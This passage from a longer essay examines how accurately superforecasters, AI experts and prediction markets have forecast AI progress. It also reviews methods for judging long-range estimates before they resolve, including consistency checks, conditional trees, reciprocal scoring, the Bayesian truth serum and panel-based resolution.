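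All four results probably occurred because LLMs improved faster than expected. If so, the results are not independent, and together they favour the experts by a ratio closer to that of a single row, between 2 and 4 to 1, than to the roughly 65 to 1 found by multiplying all four ratios. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate.

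Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology by overestimating progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The experts may have done better on AI simply because they tend to be more optimistic about the technology they study, which helps their accuracy only when progress is fast.

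In an earlier contest, by contrast, professional forecasters did better than AI experts. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted 12.7%, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. The forecasters underestimated progress again in the contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

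In the 2022 tournament, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule, so a forecaster who departs from a trend in AI should have a specific reason.

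### Milestones from the Grace surveys

In surveys led by Katja Grace, respondents estimated when particular tasks would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do them within a year if it chose to. The table compares some of the median dates from the 2016 survey with what happened. Patrick Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's 32 milestones, judged the outcomes up to February 2023.

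| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Not met by February 2023, but met since |
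| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | About 2060 | AI proved several famous conjectures in 2026, though people had posed them |

Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones to be met by February 2023, and judged that ten had been. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later or sooner, so they were about right on the overall pace.

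The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. Three of the seven milestones the experts gave a 50% to 89% chance were met. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

The scoring is a little unfair to them, because Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. When he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, so they did know something about the order. Some outcomes are also debatable, and he thought the true number of milestones met could be from 7 to 15.

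Forecasts about mathematics have since turned out to be much further off. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. AI was solving such problems within three years. The survey required a system to solve one "without more input from humans", and by most accounts the 2026 proofs did not meet that condition. But the researchers expected to wait decades and were clearly too pessimistic.

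Some of the survey forecasts can now be checked, but we can learn almost nothing from the results. In 2016, researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. That didn't happen, so the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But the result favours a forecast of 0% over theirs by only 1.1 to 1.

### Forecasts from the LEAP panel

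LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, asks more short-term questions, and several already have answers. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

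The gap looks less dramatic when counted in problems solved. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and developers test many models, which makes it more likely that at least one will do so.

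In April and May 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened, METR's highest figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

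To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. It would have reached more than six hours with the four-month doubling time that Daniel Kokotajlo was using. The experts' longer forecast implied an even slower pace. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, so the time horizon would double about every three years after reaching 3.4 hours at the end of 2026.

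The May result makes it unlikely that the 3.4-hour forecast was too high, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. METR's later figure of up to 27 hours can't settle the question because it is for a 50% success rate on a new set of tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns about this kind of change, arguing that a predicted date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the forecaster's uncertainty includes possible changes in the measuring instrument.

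The panel's most striking miss may be its forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median rose to 60% for 2040, though a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

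On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib teams certified it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search and Claude developed arguments that he doesn't yet fully understand, so the assistance was certainly substantial. The list also includes the Navier–Stokes problem, which an OpenAI model had already solved by then.

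The 20% forecast for 2030 therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, and the 60% forecast for 2040 has a score of 0.16. Specialists were surprised too. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. A forecasting question that depended on the prize would stay open until at least late 2028, because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years before considering an award.

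Questions that settle early give a biased picture of a panel's accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of ten events a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and two of them happen in 2026. Only those two questions have settled, so the panel appears to give 20% to events that always happen. The other eight can't count in its favour until the deadline. The forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis have this problem. The tournament's questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had fixed dates, so they are better evidence that forecasters were too pessimistic.

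### Long-range forecasts

All of these forecasts either covered a few years at most or resolved much sooner than people expected. Most of the evidence on longer-range forecasts is older or comes from other fields.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. The study predates deep learning's success, so it is better evidence of how people made such predictions than of how accurate today's forecasters are. It also examined predictions of when AGI would arrive, and nobody has collected a similar record of predictions about which methods would produce it.

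Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, found that they predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that AI experts can foresee AI progress, but add that progress in many technologies has been more regular than politics. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, so expertise can help over decades on some subjects. The events in that study were rare, but they still had a history of yes and no answers, and the question about AGI has no comparable history.

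It is still unclear whether short-term accuracy carries over to long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not correlate significantly with participants' views on long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks as much as everyone else did. Nobody knows the long-run answers yet, so this result doesn't show whether those forecasters will also be more accurate in the long run.

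One of the tournament's questions about AGI, due to settle in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered, according to Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so another four years might barely distinguish the two groups.

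### Does the record bear on the paradigm question?

People have underestimated AI benchmark scores in forecasting contests since 2021. If they expected low scores because they thought deep learning was close to its limits, it would follow that they also underestimate current methods.

Some of the tournament's participants doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI. Hadshar quotes the teams' summaries of the arguments behind their forecasts. One summary included the view that current research was "a dead end for AGI" and that something better than deep learning would be needed. Another reported that some experts saw fundamental limitations in deep learning, and in transformers in particular, that more data, computing power or easy algorithmic improvements could not remove. Other teams took the opposite side, citing the hypothesis that AGI needs no more theoretical breakthroughs. The systems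 that later beat the forecasts were LLMs, so people who had expected this family of methods to stall within a few years were wrong.

The summaries describe whole teams, though, so they don't show whether the participants who called deep learning a dead end were the ones who gave low probabilities to the benchmark results. A participant could have expected MATH scores to rise quickly and still have thought that LLMs would never reach AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by comparing the benchmark forecasts of participants who made the dead-end argument with the forecasts of those who didn't.

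One argument against reading much into the record is that errors about the speed of progress don't directly show whether current methods will stop short of AGI. A forecaster who predicted 2030 for a result that came in 2025 was wrong about how fast those methods would improve. The errors also vary by field, and progress in robotics has been slower than researchers expected. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether a system can keep learning on the job, which the benchmarks that people underestimated don't measure.

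Forecasters sometimes predict a high score without thinking it would mean much. The median superforecaster on LEAP expects AI to beat human superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of the superforecasters on the panel thought the test favoured AI, because it includes many questions on weather, sport and finance and allows many attempts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but its reasons come from the panel's own answers.

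Some of the surprises also came from new ideas. In 2022 few forecasters could have known how much reasoning training would improve mathematical results. If reasoning training counts as a refinement, the surprise is evidence that refinements can greatly extend what current methods can do. If it counts as a new paradigm, the surprise suggests that new paradigms arrive sooner than people expect, which would make the first AGI more likely to use a method that doesn't exist yet. The record could therefore support a higher probability on the sufficiency question and a lower one on the first-system question.

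The forecasters' surprise seems to justify a modest adjustment for someone who hasn't yet taken the benchmark results into account. Suppose forecasters had a 50% chance of underestimating progress this badly if current methods suffice, and a 40% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises the probability that current methods suffice from 60% to 65%. Someone who has already updated on the results would mostly be counting the same information twice by also updating on the forecasters' surprise.

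The record is more useful for correcting other people's old forecasts. Late dates for mathematical or programming milestones in surveys from 2022 or 2023 probably reflect a bias that later results have revealed, so a forecaster has good reason to move those dates earlier. For robotics dates, the 2016 milestones suggest a smaller correction or none. Old probabilities that current methods will lead to AGI are harder to correct, because no outcome has yet shown whether they were too low or too high.

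## Judging an estimate before the question is settled

The first AGI will settle the question, but it may be decades away and will give us only one outcome to check estimates against. Until then, we can check an estimate in other ways, the easiest of which uses only the forecaster's own answers.

### Consistency

Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if current methods suffice, and 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they don't. They have spent $1.15 to receive exactly $1. We can see the mistake without knowing whether current methods suffice.

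Other inconsistencies are harder to spot. An overall probability has to agree with the conditional ones:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

A forecaster might give a 70% chance that the first AGI will use current methods. They might also say the chance is 80% if AGI arrives by 2035 and 40% if it arrives later, with a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035. The last three numbers imply an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

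The reader of the 2020 LessWrong questions, who answered 41% directly, used the same formula to calculate 47.6% from their other answers. A was a catastrophe caused by AGI, and B was a gradual economic speed-up, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Calculating P(A given not B) requires dividing by P(not B), which magnifies errors. If the reader thought a sudden speed-up had a 20% chance, a one-point error in P(A) would change the calculated answer by five points. The 47.6% was therefore not necessarily better than the 41%.

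The gap may not have been a mistake, because the formula works only if the two conditions cover every possible future. Another reader thought AI might well kill everyone before the economy doubled that fast, and that future meets neither condition. Questions about methods can similarly leave out the future in which nobody builds AGI.

Consistent answers can still imply something the forecaster doesn't believe. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 53% chance of catastrophe, and 93% if the AI safety community stopped working. Another reader calculated that these answers implied the community had about a 43% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, while everything else combined had only a 7% chance of preventing one. Kokotajlo replied that he had answered quickly. He kept the 7% but wondered whether he had been too optimistic about the community.

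An estimate can pass these tests and still be inaccurate, since someone who is certain that AGI will come from brain simulation can give consistent answers. Failing the tests is more informative, because a forecaster whose answers disagree by 10 percentage points probably doesn't know their own opinion to within 10 points.

### Change over time

If each estimate already accounts for the changes a forecaster expects, their estimates won't drift in a predictable direction. We can test this when a forecaster has published several estimates for a question with a fixed cutoff date. If the estimates run 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly, because after the first few rises they could have predicted the next one.

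The same principle limits how far an estimate is likely to move. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Adeeb, who puts the chance of some event at one in a million. He should think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. In general, someone with a credence of *p* has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher credence *q*, because otherwise their average future estimate would exceed *p*.

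A person who gave current methods a 15% chance of reaching human-level AI in 2019 should have expected at most a 25% chance of ever raising that estimate to 60%. One person who did raise it that far may simply have seen surprising evidence. If most people who started at 15% are now at 60%, their old estimates were probably too low, although they all reacted to the same news, so they aren't independent cases.

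Estimates can also move too much. If a forecaster's credences are sound, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecaster's probability. At 40%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24, and it falls to zero when the question is settled, so the squared changes should total about 0.24 on average. A single bet moved Manifold's market on whether LLMs can reach AGI from 40% to 65%. The square of that change is 0.0625, about a quarter of the expected total, but one trader's bet surely doesn't provide a quarter of the information people will ever get about the question.

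LEAP, the monthly expert panel, has repeated only a few questions so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked again about AI's impact by 2040, 15% of those who answered both times had raised their forecast and 11% had lowered it by more than a point on the ten-point scale. That split gives little sign of drift, but the averages give more reason to suspect it. The experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier. If the superforecasters follow the experts again next time, they would do better to adopt the experts' figure now.

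### Nearer questions

A forecaster's record on short-term questions is more relevant to a distant question if the short-term questions bear on it. To find short-term questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and that would raise their probability of extinction a lot. They picked the best of these and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. The interviewer usually repeated the exercise for two later dates, each time assuming the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events that lead towards the distant outcome, with a revised probability at each step. The team turned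 the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them.

Next, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much doubt the answer would remove on average. They measured doubt by entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 50%. A question's value of information is the entropy of the current estimate minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing this value by the current entropy gives the share of doubt that the answer would remove on average.

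The job test from earlier shows how this works. A forecaster whose estimate was 60% gave a 34% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI built with current methods would learn an unfamiliar job and keep improving. The estimate would rise to 88% if that happened and fall to 45% if it didn't. The entropies of the three estimates are 0.673, 0.362 and 0.689. The average entropy after the answer is 0.34 × 0.362 + 0.66 × 0.689, or 0.578, so the answer would remove an average of 0.095, or 14% of the original entropy. With the guesses from the same table, the ten-task Marcus–Brundage test would remove 9%, a stall in METR's time horizons 7%, and another famous proof less than 1%.

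Questions about extinction were less informative than these invented examples. The best one, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' doubt. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites removed 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

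However, only eight people judged the questions, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. It is also unclear whether they would change their minds as much as they predicted. Comparing the predicted change with the actual one can be another way to check an estimate. If a forecaster said that success on the job test would raise their estimate from 60% to 88%, but it stays at 60% after a success, they should explain what they had got wrong about the test.

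McCaslin and colleagues' second measure is how much answering a question would reduce disagreement between two people. It is negative when the two expect to disagree more once they know the answer. That could easily happen with AI methods, because a new success by a model like GPT-6 Astra might raise one person's confidence in LLMs and convince another, such as Gary Marcus, that hybrid systems are the way forward.

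### Scoring people against each other

If nobody knows the answer, organisers can compare forecasters with one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The closer they get, the more they earn, and the organisers can pay them the same day. If the other team's median probability that current methods are enough for human-level AI is 60%, a prediction of 55% has a squared error of 0.0025 and a prediction of 30% has one of 0.09.

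The two teams can't consult each other, so each needs some way to guess the other's answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten post, explains that if everybody expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both teams to choose.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can win without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be careful, since they can then match her only by doing the work themselves. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026)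 describes the same weakness in peer prediction, the broader family of methods to which this one belongs. Honest answers are one stable outcome among many, and outcomes in which the answers carry no information can pay at least as well.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for matching the real outcomes, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. The second group did slightly worse than the first on another measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts.

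This is good evidence that people work hard when they have to match an accurate panel. But the organisers had promised the superforecasters prizes for matching the real outcomes, so the panel had a reason to be accurate that did not depend on anyone else's guess. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) therefore describes the experiment as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted forecast stands in for the outcome, than to two teams predicting each other. For a question about the first AGI, organisers could not award such prizes soon.

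Without that anchor, two teams can share an error and both score well. Suppose every member privately gives current methods a 40% chance of being enough but believes the others think 70%. Each should report 70%, and they would all get a perfect score for a number that none of them believes. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records won't expect one another to be biased. That is less reassuring for AI, where superforecasters gave low probabilities to benchmark results that AI systems soon achieved.

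Keeping the teams apart doesn't solve the problem either. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) notes that even forecasts people file separately can share an error. If two forecasters each have a 30% chance of being badly wrong, both will be badly wrong 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 30% of the time if they rely on the same papers.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who knows the fact should use it. But opponents have almost no chance of finding out how well a laboratory's unreleased model learns on the job, so an insider who knows this would score better by ignoring it, even though it may be the information outsiders most want.

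Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works differently. Each respondent gives their own opinion and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and their opinion earns

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An opinion therefore pays if it turns out to be more common than people expected. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately doubts scaling will expect doubt to be more common than most people predict, so they expect to gain by admitting it.

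In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, language researchers gave their own views and guessed how many of their peers would agree. 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up, could solve any important problem in their field, while the average guess was 47%. The survey didn't score answers this way, but if it had, and everyone had predicted 47%, agreeing would have scored ln(0.17 ÷ 0.47), or −1.02, and disagreeing ln(0.83 ÷ 0.53), or 0.45.

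So the sceptics would have won, but this doesn't show that they were right, because the scores would be the same whether or not scaling worked. Publicity about large models may have led researchers to overestimate how many colleagues believed in scaling. The truth serum is a way to get honest answers, and Karger and colleagues cite evidence that it does so in online surveys. But most researchers who doubt current methods already say so openly, so dishonesty is probably not the main problem with their estimates.

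### Letting a panel decide

Another approach is to treat a future panel's opinion as the answer. The forecast then has a definite outcome, and organisers can reward accuracy. But forecasting a panel's opinion is different from forecasting AI, and even LEAP's organisers confused the two.

In one of its first questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the average expert's answers as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, although they were predicted shares of a vote.

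A forecaster's best prediction of the panel's vote can differ from their own probability of rapid progress. Suppose they see a 30% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Their average prediction for the vote is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. That is the best answer if the organisers penalise squared errors, as LEAP did. If they penalised absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results.

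Yarrow Bouchard, the writer who had put the probability of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, noticed the problem. Bouchard first objected that the report had left out the words "best matching", and then that the figures didn't seem to be probabilities. Another Effective Altruism Forum writer, titotal, raised the second point with the institute, which corrected its announcement on 25 November and had corrected the full report by 2 December. According to the new text, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

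The correction can't recover what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead of a vote share. The institute's researchers defended asking about the panel because people will probably still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote can be scored. One of them added that the criticism didn't affect the results much, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal suggested asking people for their own probability and then, separately, how the panel will vote. This seems right, because readers want the first answer and the second keeps forecasters accountable.

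LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the original error, because it asks how likely a majority of the panel is to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer of 80% is therefore a real probability, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone might be 90% sure that AGI will exist by then, and think the panel would have an 85% chance of recognising it if it did and a 5% chance of wrongly announcing it if it didn't. They should answer 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 77%. A practical difficulty is that LEAP plans to run only until 2028, so any panel that exists in the 2090s will consist of other people.

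### Why market prices are weak evidence

Prediction markets usually work because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. This incentive almost disappears when the payout is decades away. Manifold's market on LLMs, for example, which stood at 74% in June 2025, closes in 2100.

Suppose a trader thinks YES and NO are equally likely, expects a YES to pay out in ten years and a NO only in 2100, and could earn 5% a year on other bets. A dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents to them today, and a dollar in 2100 less than 3 cents. They should buy YES only below 31 cents and NO only below 1.4 cents, when YES trades above 98.6 cents. Between those two YES prices, this trader has no reason to bet, so a wrong price could last for years.

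Traders who fear AGI have a reason to bet on NO. One such trader might believe YES has a 60% chance but value winnings half as much in a future where LLMs reach AGI. To them, a YES ticket is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and a NO ticket is worth 0.4, so they regard 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, as a fair price for YES. An observer who treated that price as the trader's probability would underestimate their belief by 17 points.

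Manifold's users will vote on disputed cases, so traders are partly betting on how future voters will rule. One trader expected the market to resolve YES as soon as any AGI existed, whatever its design. Another thought that scaling up an ordinary transformer probably wouldn't be enough and that AGI would take one deep insight, but that the answer was obviously yes on one reading of the question. The market lost an informed opinion when that trader called the question ill-defined and left.

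A market with a fixed date, a narrow definition and a payout within a few years would avoid most of these problems, but it would have to be about a question that can be settled sooner, such as the job test.

### A checklist for one estimate

Adam Gleave's estimate of 2019 is a good one to practise on because AI Impacts published his reasons along with his numbers.

| Check | Gleave's estimate |
|---|---|
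| Is the claim clear? | Partly. He gave two definitions and called them "quite fuzzy". He didn't say whether the figures assume that AGI arrives. |
| Do the numbers agree? | Yes. Small variants of current techniques got 10–20%, the looser claim that a researcher of the day could understand AGI got 40–50%, and something radically different got 50%. |
| Do the reasons support the numbers? | They support the 10–20% better than the 50%. |
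| Has the estimate drifted? | One interview is not enough to tell. |
| Did he name nearer events? | Yes, but without dates or probabilities. |
| How does it compare with his peers? | Rohin Shah gave about 30% to small variations. Nobody asked Gleave to predict what others would say. |
| Who would decide? | He named no judge, though a panel of researchers could rule on whether they understood a description of AGI. |

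The interviewers checked the second row themselves. Gleave had said that betting on current techniques was "reasonably unlikely to pay off", and one of them asked how this fit with his 50% estimate. He explained that he was using two definitions, a narrow one about small variants and a broad one about what a researcher could understand.

The weak point in Gleave's estimate is the 50% he gave to AGI falling outside the broad definition, which would require deep theory comparable to a new field of mathematics. His reasons included unsolved problems with memory and learning efficiency, slowing progress, and AI's history of passing fads. These are all reasons to expect new algorithms, which the broad definition already allows. He also said that a researcher from the 1970s could plausibly have understood a thesis on AGI based on deep learning. If so, nearly fifty years of AI research had produced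 nothing that would count as radically different. In the same interview, he described progress in AI as an accumulation of tricks and computing power, not sudden insights. Some of his 50% probably belonged in the middle category, AGI with new algorithms but no deep new theory.

Gleave also said he would expect AGI sooner if something he had thought impossible turned out to be easy. OpenAI Five had already moved him a little in that direction, because he hadn't expected its learning algorithm to work on such a complex game. But he didn't say how large a change a given surprise would justify. The interviewers could have asked how likely an AI was to learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person by 2026, and what his 10–20% would become if one did. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 would then have tested both answers.
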